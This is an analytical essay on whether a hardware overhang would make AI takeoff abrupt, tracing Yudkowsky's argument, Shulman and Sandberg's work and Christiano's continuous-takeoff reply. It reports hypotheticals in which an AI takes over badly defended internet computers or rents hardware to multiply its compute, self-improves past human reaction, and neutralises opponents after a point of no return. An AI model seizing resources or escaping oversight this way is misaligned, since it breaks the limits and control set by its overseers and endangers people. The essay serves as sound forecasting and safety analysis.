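# Yudkowsky's hardware overhang argument and Christiano's reply on the speed of AI takeoff

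## What a hardware overhang is and why it would matter

When somebody works out how to write a powerful AI program, there may already be more computing power than the program needs to run. This surplus is called a hardware overhang. Whoever controls it can use it immediately to run the program faster, run a larger version or run many copies. AI forecasters have argued since 2008 about whether there will be such a surplus when machines reach human ability, and how abruptly things would change if there were.

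Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. Yudkowsky expected a sudden jump in AI capability, caused partly by spare hardware, and Hanson doubted it. According to Dai and Crowley's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, the two debated live in June 2011, and in 2013 the institute published the exchange as a book that also contains a technical report by Yudkowsky. Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what their makers intend, replied in 2018 that weaker systems would come first and make the rise in capability fast but continuous. He and Yudkowsky debated the question directly in 2021.

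### Takeoff, training and running

Takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. A fast takeoff, also called a hard takeoff or FOOM, lasts hours to months and comes with little warning. In a slow takeoff, weaker systems transform the world first. Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is that world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Some researchers measure takeoff from a point before AI reaches human level. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, has published a measure that runs from when AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could do all of them. AI counts as able to do a share of tasks only if there is enough hardware to replace everyone doing them, so on this measure a chip shortage can hold back takeoff even when the software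 is good enough.

An AI needs a program and a machine to run it on. A software insight is a new idea about how to build a thinking program, as opposed to more computing power for an existing program. Developers need computing power both to train a modern AI model and to run it. They train the model by repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers until it does well on a huge body of examples. Training compute is the total amount of calculation this takes. Running compute (or inference compute) is the further calculation needed each time the finished model is used. A developer pays for training only once, however many copies of the model it goes on to run, but has to pay for running each copy.

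### The size of an overhang

The simplest way to put a number on an overhang is as a ratio:

H = C / r

Here C is the computing power that a project can obtain when its program first works, and r is the computing power that one copy needs to think at about human speed. The project can run one copy at that speed if H is 1, and a thousand if H is 1,000. If H is below 1, even a single copy thinks more slowly than a person.

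*Taboo compute overhang*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for counting only the hardware that a lab uses or could use if it wanted, rather than the world's total supply. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines an overhang more loosely, as a situation in which enough hardware for many powerful systems exists by the time the software does, and the hardware's owners can divert it to AI. The value of r depends on the program. Algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance, lowers r and so raises H without any new chips.

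This is also why saying that the world already has enough hardware for human-level AI means little without a particular program in mind. *Taboo compute overhang* reports that this was the most common reading of the term among a few friends, but rejects it because very little hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good methods. One commenter objected that the claim becomes useful again if it states how likely it is that one or two findable insights would bring the hardware requirement far below what labs already use. That version is close to what Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about.

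A project can use surplus computing power to run an AI faster as well as to run more copies of it. Salamon (2011), writing for Yudkowsky's institute, pointed out that biological minds run at a fixed rate while software can move to faster machines, so an AI whose arrival was delayed by software might think far faster than people from the day it arrives. A mind running 1,000 times faster than a human one would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. However, a thousand processors that can run a thousand copies can speed up a single copy only to the extent that its thinking can be divided into parts that run at the same time.

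### Self-improvement and pauses

Recursive self-improvement is the process of an AI improving AI design, including its own, so that each gain helps produce the next. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) list this and what they call computing overhang as separate reasons why control might pass suddenly from humans to machines. An overhang doesn't require self-improvement. If someone copies a program of fixed ability onto a million idle machines, the supply of skilled labour jumps, even though no copy is more capable than the original.

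Self-improvement can also happen without an overhang. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) models a world in which computing power stays fixed and only software improves. It finds that AI software has probably been improving faster than the research effort behind it has grown. In the model, that is enough for self-improvement to accelerate, perhaps producing far more advanced systems within months. The paper identifies two constraints on this acceleration, the limited number of experiments that fixed hardware can run at once and the months it can take to train each new model. The two processes can also reinforce each other. If a lone AI that uses all of its machine's computing power finds a way to do the same thinking with a tenth of the calculations, H rises from 1 to 10, and self-improvement has created an overhang.

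Arguments about whether governments should pause AI development involve a different sort of overhang. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) describes a hypothetical five-year worldwide ban on progress in AI capabilities. Chips keep improving during the ban, so when it ends developers can immediately train much larger systems than before. A law causes this overhang, whereas Yudkowsky's arises because nobody knows how to write the program. The worry about a pause is also about compute for training AI systems, while the older worry was about compute for running them.

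AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs of technical progress for a pause with an outside cause followed by rapid catch-up, and found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which stalled in 1939 with the war. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft during the pause, and the record rose sharply for two years from 1963, when a car with a jet engine first took it, but it did not quite return to its old trend. This is some evidence against expecting a leap after a ban. It is weaker evidence against a leap after someone finds a missing idea, because the search deliberately excluded pauses caused by technical difficulty.

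### Why a late arrival would be a sharp one

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (October 2010), Carl Shulman, then at Yudkowsky's institute, and Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, worked out how the date of human-level AI affects the speed of takeoff. They started from an argument they trace to Hans Moravec, Ray Solomonoff and Vernor Vinge. The argument is that cheap computers will exceed the human brain's processing power within a few decades, that somebody will probably write the software within two decades after that, and that human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060. Critics usually attack the second step, because people could have fast enough computers without knowing how to program them to match human intelligence.

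Sandberg's account of their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), gives evidence on that step. Faster hardware had helped with chess, computer vision and text processing, but better software often seemed to bring larger improvements. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved nearly as much. Sandberg attributed this to serial bottlenecks: the necessary insights are rare, experiments take time, and 10,000 people working for one year probably cannot beat 1,000 people working for ten.

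Suppose researchers know how to write a human-level AI and lack only a computer powerful enough to run it. The first such AI would then appear on about the largest computer anyone can afford and use all of its capacity. There would be no room for a second copy, so the number of AIs could grow only as fast as hardware does. Sandberg expected an intelligence explosion that began this way to keep pace at first with Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip) or whatever succeeded it.

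If software is the last thing missing, hardware passes the level that a human-like mind needs and keeps improving until someone has the necessary insight. By then hardware is already well past that level, and the rise can be steep from the first day. So an optimist about software should expect an early and fairly gradual takeoff, while a pessimist should expect a late and abrupt one. Sandberg thought it hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that is both late and smooth. He also thought an abrupt takeoff would be more dangerous, because most societies would be unprepared, there would be little time to make the AIs safe, and whoever came first would have strong reasons to cut corners.

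An insight is "late" in this argument if it arrives after the hardware it needs, so an insight in 2060 is on time if the hardware becomes ready in 2060. The argument is conditional and leaves open whether the hardware or the insight will in fact be missing. It also depends on a threshold at human level, below which programs are of so little use that nobody buys up the spare computing power to run them. If half-working programs are profitable to run, their owners will have used up much of the surplus before the last insight arrives, which is roughly the point Christiano raises in reply.

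The other half of the argument fits trained models poorly. Shulman and Sandberg assumed that a computer just big enough to create the first human-level AI would be just big enough to run it. But training a model takes vastly more computation than running one copy. In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares note that once training ends, the same hardware can run large numbers of fast-thinking AIs. A commenter on the AI Impacts blog infers that a single training run could take the world from nobody having a capability to anyone with the finished model being able to run many copies of it.

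So H can be large on the first day even when hardware was the bottleneck all along. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimated that OpenAI had enough computing power for about 7 million digital workers. It compared the amount of text that OpenAI's computers could process in a day with the amount that a person gets through in reading, thinking and writing. The figure covers only the tasks that AI could already do, so it measures the capacity to run copies, not whether one copy could replace a person. By October 2026 Epoch AI expected the chips then being installed to support more AI agents than the United States has workers.

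### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that the computing power a project can afford doubles every 18 months. In some year the project can afford to run one copy of a human-level program, but nobody knows how to write it yet. Someone works out how 15 years later. By then computing power has doubled ten times, so the project can run 2^10 = 1,024 copies on the first day.

If the insight had come on time, the project would have started with one copy. It would have had two after 18 months, four after three years, and about 1,000 in year 15. With the late insight, the project also has about 1,000 copies in that year, but people haven't spent the previous 15 years living with a small and growing number of human-level machines. The late arrival is more abrupt, but it doesn't put the world further ahead. If anything, it leaves the world behind, because early copies could have spent those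 years improving AI.

The size of an overhang depends as much on how fast computing power doubles as on how long the delay lasts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. At that pace, a thousandfold surplus would take five years to build up instead of 15. But OpenAI's electricity use rose more than ninefold over the same two years, so most of the growth came from buying more chips, and budgets cannot grow that fast for long.

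A thousand copies may not necessarily do a thousand times the research. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that finding the same idea twice is worth no more than finding it once. Extra researchers therefore help only if somebody can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. Some steps must also wait for others. For example, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. The table applies two simple discounts to the example. In the third column, research speed grows with the square root of the number of copies. In the last column, a tenth of the work must be done in sequence at the old pace, which limits the gain to tenfold.

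| Delay of the insight | Copies on the first day | Research speed, square-root rule | Research speed, one tenth sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 years | 4 | 2 | 3.1 |
| 7.5 years | 32 | 5.7 | 7.8 |
| 15 years | 1,024 | 32 | 9.9 |
| 30 years | about 1 million | 1,024 | 10.0 |

Under the sequential rule, the second 15 years of delay add almost nothing. Trammell does not treat such a limit on how many AI copies can usefully work together as permanent. Copies can share code and experiment logs without years of schooling, which might give the limit a large one-time increase, and better tools could keep raising it. He says researchers have barely studied whether the limit rises as fast as the number of copies.

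This is a problem for Shulman and Sandberg. They expected software to come late because adding researchers does little to speed up insight. If that is true of people, it is presumably true to some degree of a thousand copies of a human-level AI, so the overhang would help AI research less than the number of copies suggests. Faster thinking would solve part of the problem, but it would not shorten the wait for experiments. In ordinary work such as writing contracts or answering customers, however, a thousand copies can serve about a thousand times as many people as one can. That labour would be available on the first day, whether or not the copies ever improved their own design.

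## Yudkowsky's argument that spare hardware makes takeoff abrupt

Shulman and Sandberg claimed only that takeoff would be abrupt if the software came late. Yudkowsky thought it would come late, and in the 2008 debate with Hanson he gave reasons why the spare hardware would then matter. He never set these reasons out as a single argument, so the five premises below are a reconstruction from what he wrote between 2008 and 2025.

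1. AI lacks insight into how to build a thinking program, not computing power.
2. Hardware therefore grows past the level that such a program needs.
3. The missing insight arrives in a lump rather than in many small pieces.
4. A good program gains a lot from more hardware.
5. The project that has the program, or the AI itself, can get that hardware quickly.

The argument needs all five assumptions. If insights arrive gradually, people will find uses for the spare hardware along the way. If a good program gains little from extra processors, the surplus hardly matters.

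### The resource bonanza

Yudkowsky discussed hardware most directly in "Hard Takeoff", a post of 2 December 2008 that also appears in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. He imagined an AI running on a thousand processors and improving its own design so slowly that the changes it has already planned will take another 50 years. Then it obtains vastly more computing power, either by taking over badly defended computers on the internet or by finding paid work to rent machines. He called this a resource bonanza. The AI is no smarter than it was the day before, and breaking into the computers might not take much intelligence, only the patience to read a great deal of machine code.

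How much the AI gains from more hardware depends on its program. Yudkowsky wrote that he would not fear Cyc, a long-running attempt to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, even on a computer the size of the Moon. For an AI somewhere between a brute-force chess computer and a human thinker, he guessed that 10,000 times the computing power might make self-improvement only 10 times faster, which would cut the 50 years to five. If the same relation held at every scale, research speed would grow with the fourth root of the hardware, much more slowly than under the square root rule used in the table above.

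Five years is hardly abrupt, so the argument also relies on later improvements to the program being worth more, because each one now applies to 10,000 times as much hardware. Yudkowsky (2013) compares this to a business purchase in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report on how fast an AI could improve itself. A $1 million innovation that makes everything 1% better is a terrible purchase for a $10 million company but a great one for a $1 billion company. Similarly, an AI whose progress was barely perceptible could start to accelerate after suddenly gaining much more hardware, because changes that were not worth making before would now be worthwhile.

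### Fast chips and slow neurons

Yudkowsky also saw what he called a subtler overhang in the speed of individual chips. A processor in 2008 could carry out about 2 billion consecutive steps a second, while a neuron fires perhaps 100 times a second, so the chip is about 20 million times faster. Neuroscientists have a rule of thumb that whatever the brain does in real time must take fewer than 100 consecutive steps, however many neurons work in parallel. He suspected that the brain's billions of parallel parts mostly make up for this slowness by looking up stored answers instead of working them out. If he was right, a medium-sized cluster running the right program could think much faster than a person, even if it had less total computing power than a brain.

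Much of the argument depends on that suspicion. One commenter rejected it outright and compared the brain to a graphics processor, which really does carry out many calculations at once. By 2013 Yudkowsky himself gave speed less weight. He still expected very fast thinking at some stage, but doubted that faster hardware would be a key factor in sustaining an intelligence explosion. He ranked better-designed minds highest, followed by larger or faster minds, and then more minds.

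Even in 2008 he put both kinds of overhang below recursive self-improvement, which he considered the biggest and sharpest break with the past. His illustration was the difference between spending the interest on a bond and reinvesting it. Steady outside effort gives

y = mt

where y is ability, t is time and m is the rate of improvement. If ability itself drives the improvement, the equation becomes

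dy/dt = my

and growth is exponential. He thought that a self-improving AI would therefore either stall or shoot upwards, since a smooth climb at a pace convenient for humans would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

A reader correctly objected that m can take any value, so the equation does not distinguish slow growth from fast, and even a savings account earning 2% obeys it. Yudkowsky accepted that no mathematics could predict the timing, but maintained that the human timescale is a narrow range that an AI's growth would be unlikely to fall within by chance. Compounding alone does not make takeoff abrupt, so he also had to explain why the rate would be high, and hardware is part of his explanation.

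### The nuclear pile

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* examines how much more thinking ability an AI gains when it uses the ability it has to improve its program or acquire computers. Yudkowsky calls this the return on cognitive reinvestment. He writes it as k, a symbol borrowed from nuclear physics, and explains it by analogy with the first man-made chain reaction.

In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team at the University of Chicago stacked bricks of uranium and graphite into a pile. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces this way is called k, and the reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies away if it is below. Fermi had calculated that k would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. On 2 December, with the 57th layer in place, the team slowly pulled out a rod that absorbed neutrons. After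 each earlier pull the neutron count rose and levelled off. The last pull, of twelve inches, raised k to 1.0006, and the count kept climbing, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

The neutron count took two minutes to double because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge late, when fragments of the split atoms decay. Without these delayed neutrons k was only 0.9946, so the reaction could grow no faster than they appeared. If the immediate (prompt) neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The 14 doublings that took Fermi's pile 28 minutes would then have taken 1.4 seconds.

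The pace of takeoff depends on how long each round of reinvestment takes as well as on how much it returns. A new chip factory takes years to build, so an AI that had to wait for one would grow slowly, like a nuclear pile that depends on delayed neutrons. Yudkowsky argues that an AI could reinvest almost at once if it rented, bought or stole existing chips, or made better use of those it had. He points out that a hundredfold return in a year is far worse than a return of 0.1% in an hour, if the investor can keep reinvesting. The hourly return compounds to more than 6,000-fold over the year.

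For this reason Yudkowsky says his view does not rely on Moore's law continuing. The surplus in premise 2 only has to exist when the AI starts to need it. More hardware could also push k above 1 in the first place, as extra bricks did for the pile. He worried that some incautious group, excited by early results from an AI that was improving itself slowly, might run it on a hundred thousand times as much computing power. He saw little way to estimate how likely this was.

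Laboratory equipment, like chip factories, could be a source of delay. Yudkowsky allowed that an AI might think quickly and then have to wait for equipment, as astronomers wait for telescope time. But most laboratories close at night, which suggests to him that researchers are held back more by their need for sleep than by their instruments. He also thought that an AI would look for problems it could solve by thought alone, usually giving the example of predicting protein shapes. That seems optimistic about AI research itself, where the experiments are training runs that use the same scarce computers as the AI's thinking.

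Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy, and Fermi's pile is best read as a definition of what an intelligence explosion would require. Fermi could predict the layer at which the pile would go critical because physicists had measured how neutrons behave. Yudkowsky had already told the story in a November 2008 post, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, where a commenter pointed out that he had no comparable model for calculating anything about AI. He concedes this in his 2013 report and describes building such a model as an open problem.

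### Evidence from brains

A common reason for expecting k to be low is that many computing tasks need exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance. For example, each doubling of computing power adds about the same number of rating points to a fixed chess program. If all intelligence worked like this, a large amount of extra hardware would soon be used up and would improve performance only a little.

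Yudkowsky's main evidence against this comes from human evolution. A human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Better mental software evolved over the same few million years without requiring a brain a hundred times larger. The human brain also uses about a fifth of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation let it do the same thinking with slightly less energy. If extra thinking were of little use, or extra brain tissue added little thinking, natural selection would shrink the brain and the energy would go elsewhere. Because our ancestors' brains grew instead, Yudkowsky infers that better software made additional hardware more valuable, which is the same claim as premise 4 applied to human brains rather than a good AI program.

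The inference is reasonable about direction, but it gives no numbers. Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees is software, so one can infer little from the factor of four about what larger brains achieve by themselves. Among living people, brain size correlates at about 0.3 with measured IQ, and childhood nutrition could explain some of that. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours. Language and large populations also explain part of what humans have achieved, and he acknowledges that a species might get most of the benefit from such things only once. He writes that he knows relatively little about the returns on brain size.

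Yudkowsky's evidence also differs greatly from the case he applies it to. In "Hard Takeoff" he contrasted a fivefold growth in brain size over five million years with an AI that spreads to 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes. He meant this as a warning that an AI's progress need not resemble anything in human experience. But evolution had five million years to adapt the brain's software to its larger size, while an AI that got the extra hardware in five minutes would have to use it with a program written for far less hardware.

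### Hanson's objection

*Cascades, Cycles, Insight* defines an insight as knowledge that makes a range of problems easier to solve. Newton's calculus is the standard example. Yudkowsky expected programmers with insights into intelligence to gain sudden advantages over those without them. He again cited humans and chimpanzees as evidence, since their brains look similar despite their very different achievements, though he said that this only lightly suggests a threshold. A long series of small changes, each making the next easier, could have produced the same gap.

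Hanson thought a long series was the normal case. His example, from the opening posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, is Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, then use those to build even better ones. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If a small group with the right insight could ever get far ahead of the rest of the world, this one should have had a chance. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that a few more key insights, or even a look at the tools of the future, would have saved it. He argued that most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate among a large community of builders and users. He also noted that farming and industry had left their pioneers much less far ahead of everyone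 else than earlier transitions had, and he attributed this mainly to information spreading more easily.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. The important factor is how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. The mouse may have helped Engelbart's engineers, but it didn't change their brains. An AI that finds a better way to think can use it to look for the next one. On leaks, he observed that poorer countries catch up by importing knowledge, while chimpanzees never caught up with our ancestors because genes don't cross between species. He thought that AI projects with incompatible designs might be more like species than like countries. But he granted that chess programs had improved faster once programmers shared their code. This, together with Hanson's argument that AI designs would become more alike, made him take a future of many AIs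 that trade improvements significantly more seriously.

Yudkowsky's reply defends his argument about self-improvement better than his argument about the overhang. It describes an AI that is already good enough at AI research to drive its own progress. Until such an AI exists, human researchers must supply the insights, and Hanson's description of how humans innovate may well hold for them. If it does, less capable programs may use up much of the spare hardware before the AI that Yudkowsky describes arrives.

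### An AI that starts out on huge hardware

Yudkowsky considered one case with no surplus hardware, in which a large organisation runs its project on enormous amounts of hardware from the start and the first capable AI already uses a large fraction of the world's computing power. He found this "somewhat hard to analyze", because he expected AI to depend mostly on algorithms, but he could not call it implausible. Such an AI might generally think more slowly than a person, though it would still be quick at arithmetic. It could not greatly increase its computing power by renting more hardware, and new chips would take years.

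Yudkowsky thought takeoff could be fast even then. He argued that an AI that needs so much hardware probably has poor algorithms, which leaves more room to improve them, and each improvement takes effect across a huge machine. A project that deliberately built a slow AI on vast hardware to gain time to react might only give the AI a larger base to improve from. He was generally uncertain about this point.

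In the notation used earlier, H starts at 1 or below, and better software then creates the overhang. Takeoff can still be fast, but the hardware no longer explains why. The argument no longer uses premises 2 and 5, and the speed of takeoff depends on how quickly an AI can find better algorithms without spare machines to test them on. The case deserves more than the few paragraphs Yudkowsky gave it, since it is close to what Christiano regards as normal.

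### What he wrote later

Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), written mostly as an imaginary dialogue, criticizes forecasts that date the arrival of AI by estimating how much computation brains or evolution have used. In 1988 Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10 trillion operations a second and predicted human-level AI in about 2010, when he expected supercomputers to match that speed. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but human-level AI did not appear. The newest forecast Yudkowsky criticized was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, which gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052, according to *Biological Anchors*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Yudkowsky expected AI sooner, but he objected to the method. He noted that a brain runs on about 20 watts, and nobody infers that AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts.

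Yudkowsky thinks the date when somebody builds AI depends on how much hardware exists, how much people know about building minds, and how much hardware a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Only the growth of hardware is easy to graph. As knowledge grows, a mind requires less hardware, and somebody builds the AI at some point after the required amount falls below the amount available.

In this picture, the size of the overhang depends heavily on insight coming all at once. Suppose a project has a tenth of the computing power that the best known design needs, so that H is 0.1. One insight that cuts the requirement a thousandfold raises H to 100, and the project starts with a hundred copies. If ten smaller insights each halve the requirement instead, the first four raise H to 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and then 1.6. The project starts with one copy and reaches a hundred over the next six insights.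 The lines cross in both cases, but only the single insight gives the project a large surplus at the start.

Yudkowsky argued that algorithmic progress is more than a steady reduction in the computing power a task needs. Cotra's report assumed that the computing power needed for a fixed task halves every two to three years, or falls roughly fiftyfold between 2006 and 2021. If that were all that changed, he wrote, the techniques of 2006 with fifty times the computing power should reproduce anything deep learning could do in 2021, which he found absurd. This is a good argument that new ideas can do things that old ones cannot do with any practical amount of computing power. It is weaker support for one decisive insight, because researchers had many new ideas in those 15 years.

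Yudkowsky had argued to Hanson that a good AI design would work across many fields without much special engineering for each. In the same post, he admits that AlphaGo, AlphaZero, GPT-2 and GPT-3 surprised him by how far this was true. He wrote that he had meant his claims as lower bounds and had half forgotten this. In a comment that September, he said more plainly that deep learning had scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than the picture he had argued to Hanson. On this point, events had moved further from Hanson's position than Yudkowsky's own claims had. These events weaken premise 1, because if known methods improve greatly with more computing power, then computing power was part of what AI lacked. But they strengthen premise 4, because they show programs gaining a lot from more hardware.

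By 2025, when he and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky was treating hardware and algorithms as equally dangerous. The surplus he had in mind was now the training cluster itself rather than idle machines around the world. The book traces the boom in language models to a single 2017 paper, whose algorithm made it practical to train useful AIs on specialised commercial chips. *Why a research ban?*, a page of the book's online supplement, argues that governments should therefore outlaw the publication of better AI algorithms as well as restrict hardware. A limit on chips works only while dangerous AI needs more chips than the limit allows. If somebody finds a way to train such an AI on consumer hardware, which people already have at home, enforcement would have to become far more intrusive and would fail sooner. The page estimates that a ban would deter perhaps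 99.9% of people and nearly all companies, and leaves the rest to the police and intelligence agencies. It does not predict how many breakthroughs remain before AIs can build smarter AIs themselves, only that it could be one or five.

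## Christiano's reply that weaker systems come first

Paul Christiano answered the case for a fast takeoff in his February 2018 blog essay *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably have a slightly worse one. That AI would already bring almost as much economic growth and military power, so the world would change radically before the incredibly intelligent one arrived. This mainly contradicts Yudkowsky's premise that the missing insight arrives all at once.

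The essay does not discuss hardware overhang, as a commenter noted in *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019* on LessWrong, so Christiano's answer here is reconstructed from his wider argument. If a slightly worse AI comes first, it can run on the same spare computers. Its owners will already be using many of them when the better AI arrives, so the better AI adds only its small improvement over the earlier one.

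*Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique of Christiano's essay, notes that his continuous takeoff is still much faster than any mainstream view. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says he took over the gradualist side of the argument from Hanson. He and Yudkowsky agreed that superintelligent AI would transform the world, but disagreed about what would happen before that. In September 2021 Yudkowsky objected to the essay passage by passage, and then the two argued about it directly. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) published the transcript.

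### The world-output test

Under Christiano's test, a takeoff is slow only if world output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. If the two periods could overlap, every takeoff would count as slow, because every one-year doubling would fall inside a four-year doubling.

Doubling world output in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. In 2021 Christiano put actual growth at 3–4%, which doubles output in roughly 20 years. Output has never doubled in four years. Christiano was not certain that takeoff would be slow, and later put the chance of a fast takeoff by this test at about 30%.

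Yudkowsky thought the test didn't capture his position. He expected growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds. He thought weaker AI would barely affect output because regulation holds back the economy more than a lack of cleverness does. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, and most of the remaining delay is bureaucratic. Christiano replied that AI could improve factories, solar panels, robots and mining equipment, and that it was unlikely every country would refuse to build them. The closest they came to a shared marker was world growth of 10% in a year, which Yudkowsky said would sound much more like Christiano's forecast coming true if AI had clearly caused it.

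Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, has a different objection to measuring takeoff by output. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* he argues that the important date is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. This could come years before or after growth accelerates. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world growth did not pick up much until about 1850.

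Kokotajlo describes two futures that the test would misclassify. In one, new products take years to spread through the economy. Everyone has seen AI coming for a long time, yet growth jumps from 3% to 300% a year, which counts as a fast takeoff under the test. In the other, a government requisitions the country's major computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thinking. The AI neutralises its opponents but is too expensive to transform the economy quickly. Output doubles over four years first, so the takeoff counts as slow, although humans have already lost control.

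He would rather ask about the period before the point of no return: whether there have been smaller failures to learn from, whether the AIs are varied and spread across many projects, whether people are alarmed, and whether the world is already strange. These questions are harder to score than output, but closer to what people want to know when they ask about takeoff speed. Someone can prefer them and still think Christiano is right that weaker systems come first.

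### One missing insight

In the essay, Christiano wrote that it did not seem common in history for a single "secret sauce" to turn a weak technology into a transformative one, and he asked for the best examples. He thought the closest comparison was AI applications so far, which had depended relatively little on key insights.

Yudkowsky offered as counterexamples fission weapons, the Wright brothers' aeroplane, and AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from the AI company DeepMind. He said AlphaGo contained only a little that was new, yet broke the trend in Go performance. More generally, he objected that a precursor with 19 of the 20 critical insights has 95% of the technology but need not have 95% of the ability, or even 10% of the effect. He knew of no cryptocurrency that came out a year before Bitcoin with nearly all the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

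Bitcoin is a weak example because people want to use the currency that others use, so a rival that works nearly as well can still end up with almost no users. AlphaGo is a better example because Go programs have ratings that measure ability directly. Christiano attributed AlphaGo's jump to Go having passed from individual programmers to a large laboratory, and he thought the jump was equal to only a few years of ordinary progress. He agreed that a single fix often makes an individual project start working, but did not accept that this happens much at the frontier.

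Yudkowsky also gave a hardware version of his objection. If somebody puts together the pieces of a general intelligence and it works, they can make it 100 times larger by using 100 times as many graphics chips, which can't be done with a human brain. It might also run some thoughts 10,000 times as fast. It would then have much more brainpower than went into designing it, and could design a substantially smarter successor.

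In the essay, Christiano comes closest to an answer when he argues that if someone can raise a sum X to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth raising X/2 to train one that would merely transform the world, because it would make enormous profits for those six months. Yudkowsky replied that this assumes there are no thresholds, so that half the training produces roughly half the effect. He pointed out that evolution could produce *Homo erectus* before it could produce humans, but *Homo erectus* did not create half a civilisation.

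### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky had long used chimpanzees as evidence that a small change in a mind can have a huge effect. Christiano answered that chimpanzees are nearly useless at human work because evolution never selected them for it. Traits that evolution selects for improve gradually, while other traits can change abruptly. But AI developers will be trying to make their systems useful from the start, so he expected usefulness to rise much more smoothly.

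Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance, in which the result might differ because the circumstances do. He thought the human case is still evidence about which minds are possible. Natural selection added fairly few genes to an animal adapted to a chimpanzee's problems, and its descendants could eventually build nuclear power plants. A small change can therefore give a mind abilities in many fields at once, whether or not anybody was looking for that change.

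Both points seem right to me as far as they go, but

 they answer different questions. Christiano explains why the leap from chimpanzees to humans need not repeat itself, and Yudkowsky shows that a design capable of such a leap exists. Neither point settles whether engineers will reach a poor version of that design long before a good one.

Christiano thought the first general AIs would be weak, because generality is so useful that designers will accept slower and more expensive systems to get it early. Yudkowsky found this very plausible. But he said that a project with such an exciting result might run the program on 100 times as much computing power, and that nothing in Christiano's essay showed that the next big step would then take years.

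Christiano also believed that people could already build AIs that would learn by themselves to any level of ability if given enough time, but that nobody bothered because such systems would be extremely slow. This bears directly on spare hardware, though Yudkowsky could not see what it had to do with takeoff. If Christiano is right, a suitable program exists but needs far more computing power than anyone has, so H is close to zero. Better algorithms then raise H gradually, and there is never a time when computers are powerful enough to run a suitable program but nobody can write one. Christiano did not give his reasons for the claim, however, and said that his case did not depend on it.

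### Whether an earlier AI could use the spare hardware

The 2019 thread contains the most direct exchange on the overhang. One commenter argued that any AI that becomes powerful by using spare hardware will have a slightly earlier rival that uses the same hardware with somewhat worse algorithms or training data. Another replied that a rival built before the crucial insight wouldn't be good enough to exploit the hardware, while one built after it would already have the sudden advantage, so the jump would just have happened a little sooner.

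The dilemma works if the insight is a single thing that a program either has or lacks. The best reply is that insights come in parts and early versions are usually poor. Suppose a finished program would let a project run 100 copies, but the first working version needs 100 times as much computing power per copy. The project then starts with one copy and gains the other 99 as engineers make the program more efficient. In 2021 Christiano said that people seem to build the first version somewhat before it would be a really big deal, and that this order is what matters. His example was Codex, OpenAI's program for writing computer code, which he considered a much better demonstration than anything earlier but still almost useless.

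This reply depends on the early version being poor because it is wasteful, and so uses up the spare hardware. If it is poor because it is small, the hardware stays free and the program's owner can enlarge it at once. Yudkowsky allowed for something similar when he said that a dangerous new method might at first show no big jump on familiar tasks, then improve much faster with scale on tasks that few people were testing.

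During a later discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, imagined an algorithm unlike current ones that could do science as well as a person without much computing power. He said that whether researchers can reach it is a fact about the physical world. A history of mostly small innovations makes such an algorithm less likely but doesn't rule it out.

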